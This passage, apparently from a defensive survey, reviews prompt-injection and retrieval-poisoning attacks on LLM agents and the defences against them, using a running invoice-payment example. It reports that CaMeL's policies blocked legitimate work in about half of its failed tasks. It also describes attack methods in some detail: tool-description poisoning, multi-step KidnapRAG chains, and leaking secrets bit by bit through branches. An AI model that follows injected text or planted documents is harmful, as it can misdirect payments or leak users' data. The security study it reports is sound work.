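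Other attacks use tool descriptions to cause specific harmful actions. *MCPTox* (2025) examines tool poisoning, in which an attacker hides instructions in the description of a tool offered through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. In a variant called shadowing, for which *MCPXKIT* (2025) reports success rates above 70%, one tool's description changes how the agent uses another, trusted tool. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example in which a malicious description makes an agent send a user's email to the attacker through a trusted mail server. The paper shows in a formal model that blocking only the malicious server does not help, because the harmful call goes to the trusted one.

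### Rewriting the descriptions

Yu and colleagues argue that a helper's description should cover only what the helper does, what input it needs, what it returns and any limits on its use. They used a language model to classify 32,000 descriptions from three public marketplaces. Roughly nine in ten omitted the input, and between 23% and 36%, depending on the marketplace, contained material outside the four categories. Because extra material is already common, an attacker's additions would not look unusual.

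Their defence, DescGuard, rewrites an outside supplier's description of a helper once, at registration. Ordinary code first removes invisible characters and formatting marks. A language model then tones down emphatic wording, extracts the four permitted kinds of information, and restates them as facts about that helper alone. This removes advice on how to plan, remarks about other helpers and unlimited claims of ability. A separate model call checks each stage, and a description that keeps failing never reaches the planner.

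The researchers tested DescGuard against three of the eight strategies, and the system again solved between 82% and 86% of tasks. With DescGuard, the web helper was back in 57% of plans under the exclusion attack. Instructions demanding unnecessary work fell only from 54% to 48% of subtasks, still above the normal 40%. When the descriptions were honest, DescGuard reduced the share of tasks solved from 84% to 82% (about one task).

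DescGuard does not check whether a description is true. If a description falsely claims that a helper returns verified bank details, DescGuard would probably leave the claim in, because it is a specific statement about the helper itself. Yu and colleagues also accept that an attacker who can study the defence could write a description to fool the rewriting model. An operator with only a few helpers could more simply write the descriptions in-house.

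### What each attacker must control

Of the five places, the planner's input and the executor's report are the easiest for an outsider to reach, because both can include text from emails or web pages. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) lists similar openings in coding agents: project documentation that any contributor can edit, comments in source code, and the output of test programs.

An attacker who alters a helper's description still has to get the planner to see it. One way is to publish the helper in a marketplace and wait for someone to install it. Under the Agent2Agent protocol, a standard that lets agents find one another and delegate tasks, the attacker needs only a web domain on which to publish an "Agent Card" and an orchestrator that fetches it. In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) checked 36.1 million domains and found 310 valid cards. Two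 reviewers judged 27 of them suspicious and one malicious. One live card included a sentence recommending its own product above all others for a certain kind of request. Providers can sign their cards, but a signature proves only who published a card, not that its contents are true.

Screening can help, but its effectiveness depends heavily on the model. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues tested nine models on real cards in which they had planted manipulations. The best model caught 97% of the manipulations, and the worst caught 34%. The researchers did not measure how often a manipulated card would mislead an orchestrator.

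To change a saved plan, an attacker needs write access to wherever the system keeps it. Patlan and colleagues list poorly protected files on the user's device, third-party cloud storage and compromised browser extensions as possible routes. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes agents that keep their memory and settings in plain files with no integrity check, which an installed add-on can edit. An attacker could therefore gain write access by persuading a user to install a malicious add-on. This is harder when the company keeps the plan on its own server and allows no add-ons.

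The message from planner to executor is the least realistic target for an outsider, since both components normally run inside the same system. It becomes a more realistic target if another organisation runs one of them. In the invoice assistant, all the components belong to the company, and the main concern is the executor's report, which can carry text from any supplier's email back to the planner.

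## Fixing the plan before reading untrusted data

In the plan-then-execute design, an agent's planner receives only the user's request, not tool results. Ordinary software then makes the agent follow the fixed plan.

### What a fixed plan prevents

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the design with an assistant that can read and write a user's email and calendar. The user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. The assistant plans two calls, one to read today's calendar and one to email John Doe, and leaves only the body of the email blank. If an outsider has put instructions in a calendar entry, the assistant reads them when it fills in the body, and they can change the body to anything. They cannot add a third call or change the recipient, because the assistant fixed the calls and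 the recipient before it read the entry.

This property, called control-flow integrity, means that untrusted content cannot add actions to those the trusted request allows. The software guarantees it by rejecting any call outside the plan, even if an injection completely fools the model.

The guarantee depends on the executor, the component that carries out the steps. Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, note that the executor can be anything from plain code to a complete agent that breaks a single step of the plan into smaller steps of its own. If the executor is an agent, an injection can redirect its work within a step, using whatever tools it has then. Del Rosario and colleagues therefore recommend giving the executor only the tools for the current step, so that an agent adding up costs cannot send email.

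An email could not make the fixed-plan invoice assistant forward the mailbox to a stranger. But the plan contains a loop, so the number of payments depends on how many invoices the model finds, and a fake invoice adds a payment through a step the accountant requested. If the plan takes account numbers from the emails instead of the shared collection, the sender also chooses where the money goes.

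### Keeping the planner away from the text

A plain list of steps is too rigid for many tasks, which need decisions along the way. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting the work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request, makes the plan and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads that text instead.

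Ordinary software passes values between the privileged and quarantined models. If the privileged model needs an email address from a document, it has the quarantined model find it, and the software stores the answer under a name such as $VAR. The privileged model can then write a call that sends a message to $VAR, and the software substitutes the real address only when it makes the call. The privileged model, which chooses the actions, receives only the name, so an instruction hidden in the document never reaches it.

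In code-then-execute, the privileged model writes a complete program instead of directing the work step by step. The calendar task takes three lines: read the calendar, have a quarantined model format the result, and send it to John Doe. A program can also contain loops and conditions, so it can handle several outcomes. But an attacker can still use the calendar to rewrite the body of the email.

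Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe three other patterns. In the action-selector pattern, the model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. In the map-reduce pattern, a separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as whether a file is an invoice, so a malicious file can at most cause its own misclassification. Context minimisation removes the user's request from the prompt before the model composes its reply, which limits the damage when the request itself contains an injection. All six patterns deliberately prevent an agent from attempting arbitrary tasks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees.

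### Tags on every value

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL, which also protects the values. Willison (2025) welcomed it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* as a break from two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress".

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The privileged model writes a program in a restricted form of Python, and an interpreter runs it and makes the tool calls. The interpreter attaches two tags to every value. *Sources* records where the value came from, and *Readers* records who may see it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that examines the call, its arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call. For example, the policy for changing a password allows the call only if the new password came from a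 trusted source.

The following program, adapted from one that Nikolaou and colleagues use, is for a user who wants to tell Bob about a meeting:

```
1  posts   = read_channel("general")
2  address = ask_quarantined("Find Bob's address", posts, type=EmailAddress)
3  send_message(address, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

In line 1, the interpreter fetches the channel's messages and stores them as `posts`. Their source tag marks them as untrusted, because other people wrote them. The privileged model had finished writing the program before this line ran, so nothing in the messages can change lines 2 and 3.

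On line 2, the interpreter gives `posts` to the quarantined model and accepts only an email address in return. The model has no tools to call, but a malicious message can still make it return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The interpreter stores the answer as `address`, which keeps the untrusted tag from `posts`.

On line 3, the policy for sending messages checks both arguments. The text is trusted because it came from the user's request, but the address is untrusted. If the policy requires a trusted recipient, the interpreter blocks the call.

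Without the policy, the program would have sent the message to the attacker, even though it ran exactly as written. But the policy would also refuse Bob's real address. That address came from the same channel and has the same tag, which records where a value came from but not whether it is correct.

The invoice assistant has the same difficulty. A policy could accept account numbers from the shared collection and refuse any that came from an email. That would stop a supplier's email from redirecting a payment, but the operator would still have to decide whether to trust a collection that staff in several departments can edit.

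### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, the benchmark from which PEAR took its user tasks, contains 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attack cases in the same four settings. It measures both how often attacks succeed and how often an agent completes the user's task, because an agent could avoid every attack by doing nothing.

*ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) and *AutoDojo* (2026) both ran CaMeL and an undefended agent on AgentDojo, though *AutoDojo* used three of the four settings.

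| Study | Model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 67.0% | 24.7% | 33.9% | 0% |
| *AutoDojo* | GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 58.6% | 0% |
| *AutoDojo* | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 50.4% | 0.3% |
| *AutoDojo* | GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 6.9% | 1.8% |

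Other reruns of CaMeL produced similar results. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of the 629 attacks succeeded and that CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. *Kairos* (October 2026) reports an attack success rate of 0.4% and a completion rate of 40.4%. In the few attacks that succeeded, a false value may have passed through a step that no policy restricted.

CaMeL's security therefore holds up well across models, but its usefulness varies a great deal. GPT-5.4-mini kept about two-thirds of its undefended completion rate, whereas GPT-4o-mini kept well under half. The models in the table are all small, and a stronger one would probably write better programs. But GPT-5.4-mini also resisted most attacks without CaMeL, so an operator would give up 25 percentage points of task completion to reduce attack success by about five points. That trade makes sense only where one successful attack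 would do serious harm, or where attackers will keep adapting until an attack succeeds.

Better models would fix only some of CaMeL's failures. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL and their own extension of it on the 97 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks. CaMeL completed 49. In 22 cases, both systems ran a program that did not do what the user wanted, which a better planner could fix. In another 17, both refused to run the program because it broke a security policy. Most of the remaining nine failures also appear to be refusals, based on who was allowed to read a value. Security policies therefore blocked legitimate work in roughly half of the tasks CaMeL failed.

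### When the steps depend on what the agent reads

An agent can't fully plan some tasks before it reads untrusted data. For example, a user might ask it to find the latest email from their boss and follow the instructions in it. The email is untrusted, but it is the only source of the steps, so a plan written beforehand must either leave them out or let the email determine what the agent does.

*AgentDyn* (2026) tests agents on tasks closer to this kind. It has 60 ordinary tasks and 560 attack cases, with longer sequences of actions than AgentDojo and some legitimate instructions from third parties. Wang and colleagues ran CaMeL on it with three models, and CaMeL completed no tasks with any of them. One of the models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, completed 70% of the tasks without a defence. CaMeL's attack success rate was also zero, but this is weak evidence of security because the agent completed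 no tasks.

Wang and colleagues also measured how well plans anticipate such tasks. A complete plan written at the start matched the course of the task in only 10% to 16% of cases, depending on the model, while predictions of the next tool were right in 59% to 72%. Some of this gap exists because a whole plan has many more chances to be wrong than a single prediction, but the low match rate for complete plans explains why rigid plans fail on these tasks.

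An agent can also need a new plan because a tool call has failed. If the planner sees the error message before trying again, and that message repeats part of an email or web page, the planner has read untrusted text. There is then no guarantee that the new plan is free of that text's influence.

The design also depends on the user's request being trustworthy. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a user may be malicious, or may paste in text from an attacker's website without noticing what it contains. If the accountant copies a supplier's email into the request, the planner treats the supplier's words as the accountant's. Source tags do not help, because they mark everything in the request as coming from the user.

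### Leaks through branches

A program with conditions can reveal private information without ever sending it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, a November 2026 analysis with proofs checked by the proof assistant Isabelle, shows how. It compares an agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same checks, but whose model never obeys untrusted content. For any two possible values $s_1$ and $s_2$ of the user's private data, the agent is relatively secure if

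$$\text{the agent separates } s_1 \text{ from } s_2 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the reference separates } s_1 \text{ from } s_2$$

where "separates" means that some input from the attacker leads to different observations for the two values. This definition accepts disclosures that the task itself involves. If the user wants the agent to send their calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, an injection that obtains the calendar has gained nothing new. An injection that obtains a password reset code has.

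The analysis applies this test to 25 small agents, including three versions of the dual-LLM design. In the version without tags, the quarantined model can copy the user's private notes into an answer that the plan then sends to the attacker. In the second version, CaMeL-style tags mark the notes as private, and a policy blocks the agent from sending private values. This version is secure whatever the quarantined model does, but the policy also blocks the honest reply.

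The third version has the same tags but a different plan. The program asks the quarantined model a yes-or-no question and sends 1 for yes and 0 for no. The planner wrote both numbers into the program, so they are public constants and every message passes the policy. But an injected email can make the quarantined model base its answer on the private notes, for instance by answering yes only if the first digit of a code is odd. The attacker then learns from the number sent whether that digit is odd.

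The tags miss this leak because they follow data from one value to the next. The private data affected the program's control flow, by determining which line ran, but didn't go into the number 1 itself. One branch reveals a single bit, but an agent that answers many emails this way could reveal many bits. A six-digit code has a million possible values, fewer than $2^{20}$, so 20 well-chosen replies would be enough to identify it.

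CaMeL's STRICT mode is meant to close this channel by also tagging values with the conditions that led to them. The analysis covers only the NORMAL mode and leaves STRICT to future work. STRICT would probably cause more refusals, since anything sent after a private decision would itself become private.

An operator could instead ask the user to approve sensitive calls, but the same analysis shows that the protection depends on what the user approves. If the user approves the use of a tool, an injected call can use up that approval before the planned call does, so the attacker receives private data and the user's own message is never sent. If the user approves the exact content, an injected call succeeds only when it sends what the user had already agreed to send. This is secure against an attacker who sees only the messages, though the timing can still reveal whether a secret matches the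 approved text. The accountant should therefore approve a specific account number and amount rather than just the act of making a payment.

A simpler rule makes the agent relatively secure whatever its plan. As soon as the agent first reads untrusted content, the software withdraws every tool that an injection could call, and never restores them. The proof assumes that each injection produces one call and that secrets don't affect when the model follows an injection. The invoice assistant can't use this rule because it has to pay after it reads the mail.

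### Programs for web agents

Piet and colleagues argued in May 2026 that most web tasks don't need an agent to improvise. They attributed the apparent difficulty of fixing a plan in advance to interfaces, because web agents usually discover what a page offers by looking at it. They found that a fixed program with no language model at run time could complete 81% of the tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of self-hosted shopping, forum and software-development sites. The remaining tasks needed a model only to interpret text, for example to summarise reviews, and none needed new steps derived from what the agent read. They analysed the tasks but did not test a working agent, and they assumed that every website offered a complete and trustworthy set of operations.

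A program can fix the instruction to click on something, but what the click does depends on the page, and an attacker may still influence what the agent clicks. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies CaMeL's approach to agents that work from screenshots, and some attacks on what the agent sees still succeed. One uses a fake cookie banner. Another alters pixels, and it got past the study's strongest defence, in which different models check the screenshot and the page's underlying structure.

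*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes Baya, a web agent whose planner uses predefined operations instead of clicks. For each website, the researchers prepared by hand a catalogue of operations, such as searching for a product, and documented their inputs, results and errors. Some operations call the website's own programming interface, and others run trusted browser scripts. Without access to the live site, a coding agent turns the user's request into a Python program that uses only these operations, and tests the program against simulated responses. A separate process then runs it on the real site.

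Baya also addresses the problem of replanning. If the program fails, the coding agent receives its earlier program and a restricted error message, and can revise the program up to three times. The message may indicate that a quantity is missing or that the site does not support a certain filter, but it must not contain reviews, usernames or any other text from the site's users. This preserves the guarantee only if whoever prepares the catalogue keeps such text out of the error messages, because Chow and colleagues' threat model excludes operations that repeat an attacker's text.

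Baya completed an average of 77.8% of 581 WebArena tasks across three models. A step-by-step agent with the same operations and a browser completed 66.7%, and one with only a browser completed 55.1%. Chow and colleagues suggest that focused operations and a complete program leave fewer decisions to get wrong. The plan's format also mattered. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, an earlier version of Baya that wrote its plan as structured data completed 66.9%, averaged over the four sites, while the version that wrote Python completed 82.4%.

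Baya took no step towards the attacker's goal in any of the security test's 84 attack cases. The step-by-step agents took at least one such step in 16.2% of cases with the operations and 25.5% without. They completed the attack in at most 5.6% of cases for any combination of model and site. Eighty-four failed attacks alone would be compatible with a true success rate of about 3.5%. The design is stronger evidence, because the model that writes the program never sees the live site.

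Baya's results look better than CaMeL's partly because it defends against fewer attacks. It protects control flow but doesn't address what Chow and colleagues call outcome manipulation, in which an injection changes the result of a step the user did request. Baya therefore needs no policies on values, so such policies never cause it to refuse legitimate work. In practice, injections had little opportunity to affect most of its programs, because only 11 of 627 passed website text to a language model while running. The rest used ordinary code for tasks such as sorting and matching.

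The design takes 327 seconds and costs $0.70 per task, compared with 87 seconds and $0.34 for the step-by-step agent with the same operations. It also completed fewer tasks in some settings. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, Baya completed 61.1% of the ordinary tasks in the forum part of the security test, compared with 91.7% for that step-by-step agent. The figures don't include the work of preparing the catalogues, which someone must also maintain as the websites change.

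### Checking the program before it runs

CaMeL applies its policies to one call at a time, as the program makes it. The policies can't easily express a rule about the whole program, such as requiring it to close every support ticket it opens. They may also stop a program partway through its work.

Nikolaou and colleagues designed CaMeLoT to check the program first. It translates the program into a finite set of states, one for each point the program can reach, and labels each state with the tools called so far and the sources of the values in use. A model checker, a tool that examines every possible path through such a system, then tests the result against rules in temporal logic. One of the rules is

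$$\mathbf{AG}\big(\text{send money} \Rightarrow \neg(\text{recipient tainted} \lor \text{amount tainted})\big)$$

where **AG** means "at every point on every path", and a tainted value is one that may have come from an untrusted source. CaMeLoT would reject the program for messaging Bob under a similar rule, before reading a single post. It then describes the faulty path to the privileged model and asks for a repair. This is a safe form of replanning because no tool has run, so the feedback cannot contain an outsider's text.

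The rule on sending money would reject every run of the invoice assistant, since the amount always comes from a supplier's email. A more practical rule would accept the amount within limits and require the account number to come from the lookup. Someone has to write such rules for each kind of task, and the guarantee covers only what those rules enforce.

CaMeLoT could reproduce 22 of the 28 policies that CaMeL uses on AgentDojo. The other six depend on facts known only at run time, such as who has access to a file, so CaMeL still has to enforce them. The researchers also wrote seven unsafe plans for an agent that handles security alerts. CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one, although the researchers had chosen rules that go beyond what CaMeL can express. CaMeLoT assumes that a loop can repeat any number of times, so it can reject a safe program.

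### Comparing actions with a looser plan

Two other systems keep the step-by-step agent and use a plan only to check its actions. *PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026) adds a planner that is given the user's request and the tool descriptions, but nothing the agent retrieves, and produces a set of expected actions. When the agent proposes a call, PlanGuard allows it if it exactly matches an expected action and blocks it if the tool is not in the set. If the tool is expected but the values differ, PlanGuard uses a language model to check whether the difference is harmless.

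Gong and Deng tested this on the InjecAgent benchmark, using an agent they had told to obey any command in a tool result. PlanGuard reduced the attack success rate from 72.8% to 0% and wrongly blocked 1.49% of legitimate actions. Without the language model's judgement, the exact comparison also stopped every attack but blocked 27% to 38% of legitimate actions.

The block on unexpected tools is guaranteed to stop calls to tools the task doesn't need, provided the planner doesn't list them. The judgement about values only makes a successful attack less likely, and the judging model reads the agent's own explanation for the call, which an injection may have shaped. The benchmark probably did little to test this judgement, since its attacks generally call for a tool unrelated to the user's request. In the invoice case, the payment tool is in the expected set and the planner cannot know the account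 numbers in advance, so the judging model would have to check every payment, including any to an attacker's account.

ActGuard, from Wang and colleagues, is looser still. At each step, the agent chooses an action and also predicts one to three tools it may need next. If its next action uses a different tool, ActGuard does not block the action but looks for the text that prompted it. It removes one passage $s$ at a time from the history $H$ and measures how the probabilities of two tools change, the one the agent chose ($f$) and the most likely of those it had predicted ($f'$):

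$$\Delta(s) = \log\frac{P(f \mid H)}{P(f \mid H \setminus s)} - \log\frac{P(f' \mid H)}{P(f' \mid H \setminus s)}$$

The full version also adjusts for the length of the tools' names. A positive score means the passage favoured the unexpected tool over the predicted one. ActGuard sends such passages to another language model, which decides whether they contain an injection. If they do, ActGuard hides them and the agent chooses again. If the agent chooses a tool that ActGuard predicted, ActGuard traces the values in the call, such as an address or a link, back to the text they came from and has the same model check that text.

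With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDyn, ActGuard reduced the attack success rate from 51.1% to 2.1%, and the agent completed 48.3% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than without a defence. On AgentDojo, attack success fell from 33.9% to 0.4%, again with no loss of completed tasks. ActGuard preserves usefulness much better than CaMeL, but its design does not rule out an attack. The agent makes its predictions after reading untrusted text, so an injection could influence them, and the language model that makes the final decision can be wrong. Wang and colleagues tried repeating the injection many times and addressing instructions to the checking model. Neither raised the success rate, though an attacker who could keep revising the attack might do better.

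Their tests also show that checking values as well as tools stops many more attacks. On AgentDyn's everyday tasks, the attack success rate was 3.0% with the complete system and 24.5% when the researchers removed the step that traces values to their source. Many of those attacks used a tool the agent was expected to call and changed only its inputs.

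## False documents in retrieval

An attacker can also use knowledge poisoning to change the inputs of an expected tool call. For example, the attacker could plant a page with the wrong account number in the invoice assistant's shared collection. Training a model to ignore injected instructions does not help, because the page does not have to contain any.

### From document to answer

Most research on knowledge poisoning studies retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which typically works in five stages:

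1. The software splits each document into short passages, often of about 100 words.
2. An encoder, which is a small language model, turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. When a question arrives, the encoder turns that into an embedding too, and a retriever scores every passage by its similarity to the question.
4. The software places the $K$ highest-scoring passages in the prompt, where $K$ is usually five or ten.
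5. The language model answers the question using those passages.

For a question $Q$ and a passage $T$, the score is usually the dot product of the two embeddings:

$$s(Q, T) = f_Q(Q) \cdot f_T(T)$$

This score measures how closely a passage resembles the question, not whether the passage is true or who wrote it, so a page with a false account number can score as high as a page with the correct one.

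In on-demand retrieval, the agent can go through these stages several times. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) describes each step as a choice to search, reason, use another tool or stop, based on everything the agent has gathered so far.

### Retrieved and believed

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, identified two conditions for a successful false document. The retriever must select it for the target question, and the model must give the attacker's answer after reading it. If the attacker has $M$ target questions $Q_i$, each with a chosen false answer $R_i$, the problem is to find a set of planted documents $\Gamma$ that achieves

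$$\max_{\Gamma} \; \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{LLM}(Q_i, \mathcal{E}(Q_i, D \cup \Gamma)) = R_i\big]$$

Here $D$ is the original collection and $\mathcal{E}$ returns the top $K$ passages. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the model gives the false answer and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the attack success rate.

Solving for both conditions directly would require access to the model and the collection. Each false document is instead built from two parts, one for each condition. The first repeats the target question so that the document closely matches it and is retrieved. The second is a short passage, written by a language model, that supports the false answer. An attacker needs no access to the system but has to predict the question, which is easy when, for example, an assistant looks up the same suppliers every week.

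Neither part was reliable alone. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, planted copies of the question alone made up all the retrieved results but produced the false answer only 3% of the time. The supporting passages alone made up about half of the results and produced the false answer 69% of the time. With both parts, the attack produced it 97% of the time.

The full attack also succeeded on 99% and 91% of questions from two other sets, which Google's PaLM 2 answered using collections of millions of passages. These figures depend heavily on the set-up. Zou and colleagues planted five documents per question and the system retrieved five, so the model usually had no true passage to compare them with. The attack succeeded less often when the system retrieved more than five.

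They also tried several defences. Rewording the question before the search reduced the attack's success rate on Natural Questions only from 97% to 87%. A filter for unnatural text could not separate the planted documents from ordinary ones, because a language model had written the planted documents fluently. *RAGSentinel* (2026) notes that any defence that examines only a document's wording relies on something the attacker controls.

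### A single document

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) objected in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that planting enough documents to outnumber the true ones takes a lot of effort and is easy to notice. With one planted document per question, PoisonedRAG succeeded 69% of the time against GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions. Their own attack, CorruptRAG, reached 97% with one document, and a version rewritten as more natural prose reached 95%.

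CorruptRAG does better because it discredits the true passages. The planted document mentions the correct answer, calls it outdated, and presents the false answer as the latest information. Even if several other retrieved passages support the correct answer, the model can then treat them as outdated. Claiming that the correct details are outdated would also suit an attack on the invoice assistant, because suppliers do change banks.

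When Zhang and colleagues showed the model more true passages as a defence, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 69% to 14%, but that of the natural-prose version of CorruptRAG fell only from 95% to 81%. They also used a language model to screen documents for attacks. It caught 95% of attacks containing explicit instructions but only 10% of CorruptRAG attacks, and it wrongly flagged 20% of clean documents.

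*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed story. The false document states the accepted answer, describes invented events that overturned it, and then names several authorities that supposedly support the new answer. With one such document per question, the attack succeeded between 61% and 91% of the time across 12 combinations of model and question set. It matched or beat CorruptRAG and the other attacks tested in every combination.

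An attack can succeed when its planted document reaches the prompt, even if that document doesn't rank first. On Natural Questions, a planted document ranked first for 90% of questions under PoisonedRAG but only 47% under ToxicRAG. Yet against Llama 3 8B, one of the models tested, PoisonedRAG succeeded 32% of the time and ToxicRAG 88%.

The percentages are less informative. The Natural Questions collection held 100 planted documents and at most 127 clean passages, so nearly half of it was false. The models were also small, and each figure comes from a single run.

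### Four designs compared

In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) tested whether a system's design affects how often a false document succeeds. Korn planted one false document for each of 921 Natural Questions in a collection of 2.68 million passages. Every design used GPT-5-mini, and three of the four retrieved ten passages per search. Before the attack, the top ten passages for each question included at least one with the correct answer.

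The four designs handled the passages differently:

- Single-pass retrieval searched once and answered in one model call.
- On-demand retrieval let an agent search repeatedly, open individual documents and decide when to stop.
- The debate design gave each of the ten passages to a separate agent. The agents argued over several rounds, and another model call wrote the final answer.
- The recursive language model received every passage from any article that appeared in the top 100 results, typically about 2,600 passages. It wrote code to search and compare them, and called itself to examine parts of the text.

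Korn used two kinds of false document. One was a plain passage stating the wrong answer. The other was the natural-prose version of CorruptRAG.

| Design | Correct without an attack | Attack success, CorruptRAG | Attack success, plain document | Incorrect answers under CorruptRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pass | 92.0% | 81.9% | 49.3% | 73% |
| On-demand | 92.4% | 43.8% | 14.9% | 29% |
| Debate | 56.6% | 45.5% | 44.7% | 2% |
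| Recursive | 91.5% | 24.4% | 16.1% | 29% |

The attack success rates cover only questions that the design answered correctly without an attack and for which it retrieved the false document. The last column is the share of all 921 responses that gave a definite wrong answer, calculated from Korn's counts.

Single-pass retrieval was more than three times as vulnerable to CorruptRAG as the recursive model, so design clearly matters. But the last column changes the comparison among the other designs. In the debate design, Korn counted 478 successful attacks but only 14 incorrect answers. Most of the other successful attacks must have produced hedged answers, which present both possibilities without choosing between them.

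Hedging also explains much of the difference between on-demand retrieval and the recursive model. The two systems gave almost the same number of incorrect answers, 270 and 269, but on-demand retrieval hedged on 18% of questions and the recursive model on 1.5%. The recursive model was still more useful under attack, with about 69% of its answers correct, compared with 51% for on-demand retrieval.

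The distinction matters when an agent acts on the answers. If the invoice assistant reports two conflicting account numbers, the payment software can hold the payment and ask an accountant, but it gets no warning if the assistant confidently gives the wrong number. For a company willing to check the doubtful cases, on-demand retrieval may be as safe as the recursive model and much faster. Its median response time was 11 seconds, compared with 80 for the recursive model and 6 for single-pass retrieval.

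Korn's experiment can't show why the recursive model did best. The model's method of comparing passages may have helped, or the one false document may have had less influence among 2,600 passages than among ten. On-demand retrieval resisted the plain false document about as well while reading far less, so a model doesn't need to read that much to resist a simple contradiction.

Even without an attack, the debate design gave no definite answer to 41.4% of questions, hedging on 29.6% and failing to answer 11.7%. Korn's version differs from the original design, which may explain part of this. Another likely reason is that many retrieved passages don't contain the answer. Korn assumes that nine of the ten agents hold correct documents, but when Zhang and colleagues checked 50 of these questions, most had fewer than three relevant passages in the top five. Most of the debating agents may therefore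 have had nothing useful to contribute.

### Framing and search ranking

CorruptRAG has two advantages over a plain false document. It repeats the question, so the retriever almost always selects it, and it presents its claim more persuasively. Korn separated these effects by looking at the set of questions $Q_\cap$ for which the system retrieved both kinds of document:

$$\text{framing effect} = \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{CorruptRAG}}(Q_\cap) - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{plain}}(Q_\cap)$$

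where ASR is the attack success rate. Korn attributed the rest of the overall difference between the two attacks to search ranking.

| Design | CorruptRAG's total advantage | From search ranking | From framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pass | 50.2 points | 18.0 | 32.2 |
| On-demand | 34.5 points | 4.3 | 30.2 |
| Debate | 17.7 points | 19.5 | −1.8 |
| Recursive | 8.4 points | 0.2 | 8.2 |

Framing mattered more than ranking in every design except debate, where framing had no detectable effect. A debating agent passes on its own answer instead of the original passage, which may remove the persuasive language. The split between framing and ranking is approximate, because repeating the question might also make a document more convincing, and Korn's method would count that as framing.

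Improving the search would therefore leave most of the problem unsolved for three of the designs. Once it reached the prompt, even the plain document led single-pass retrieval to a wrong answer on about half of the questions.

Three features of the experiment suggest that the invoice assistant would do worse. Many of the answers were probably in GPT-5-mini's training data, which may have helped it reject false ones, but a supplier's bank account number would not be there. Questions with short answers also tended to be vulnerable in all four designs, and an account number is short. Finally, Korn used the same documents against every design, but a real attacker could write one for a particular system.

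### Steering the next search

On-demand retrieval resists a single false document because a second search can return true passages to compare it with. Zou and colleagues found some of this resistance in 2024, when they planted five documents per question to attack a ReAct agent. The attack succeeded on 52% to 72% of questions, compared with over 90% for single-pass retrieval.

But the agent writes its second query after reading the results of the first, so a document can influence what the agent looks for next. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *KidnapRAG*, published in July, turned this into an attack that uses a sequence of documents:

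1. The attacker puts the target question to the system and notes the search queries it displays, as many research assistants do.
2. For each query, the attacker publishes a bait document. It claims that a term in the question is invalid or has a new meaning, and recommends searching for an invented phrase.
3. Only the attacker's documents contain that phrase, so they face almost no competition in the next search. Each one recommends another search that leads to the next document.
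4. The last document tells the agent to give the attacker's answer.

The attack combines knowledge poisoning with an explicit injected instruction at the end. By then, the agent has spent several steps reading only the attacker's account of the task. With an ordinary false document, the agent would typically notice the conflict and return to the user's question.

Choi and colleagues tested ReAct and WebThinker, an agent design for reasoning models, on three sets of questions that require several searches. The table gives the range of attack success rates across the three sets.

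| Agent and model | KidnapRAG | Same content in one document | PoisonedRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, Qwen2.5-32B | 39–66% | 12–41% | 2–10% |
| ReAct, Llama 3.3 70B | 62–78% | – | 0–8% |
| WebThinker, QwQ-32B | 46–57% | 6–25% | 2–5% |
| WebThinker, DeepSeek-R1-32B | 23–53% | – | 2–9% |

Success fell sharply when the researchers merged the sequence of documents into one, even though the content was the same. Longer sequences often raised success, but only up to a point. With QwQ-32B on one question set, success rose from 19% with no intermediate documents to 51% with three, then fell to 31% with four.

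A lone false document can still mislead an agent, despite PoisonedRAG's low success rates in these tests. The attacker's answer in them was a fixed harmful statement, which would be an implausible reply to most of the questions. When Korn used plausible false answers, a single document succeeded against 43.8% of the questions that on-demand retrieval otherwise answered correctly.

The chain can also do damage without its final instruction. When Choi and colleagues removed the last document, the Qwen agent never gave the attacker's answer, but its accuracy on one question set still fell from 68% to 24%. A similar attack on the invoice assistant could prevent payments without stealing anything.

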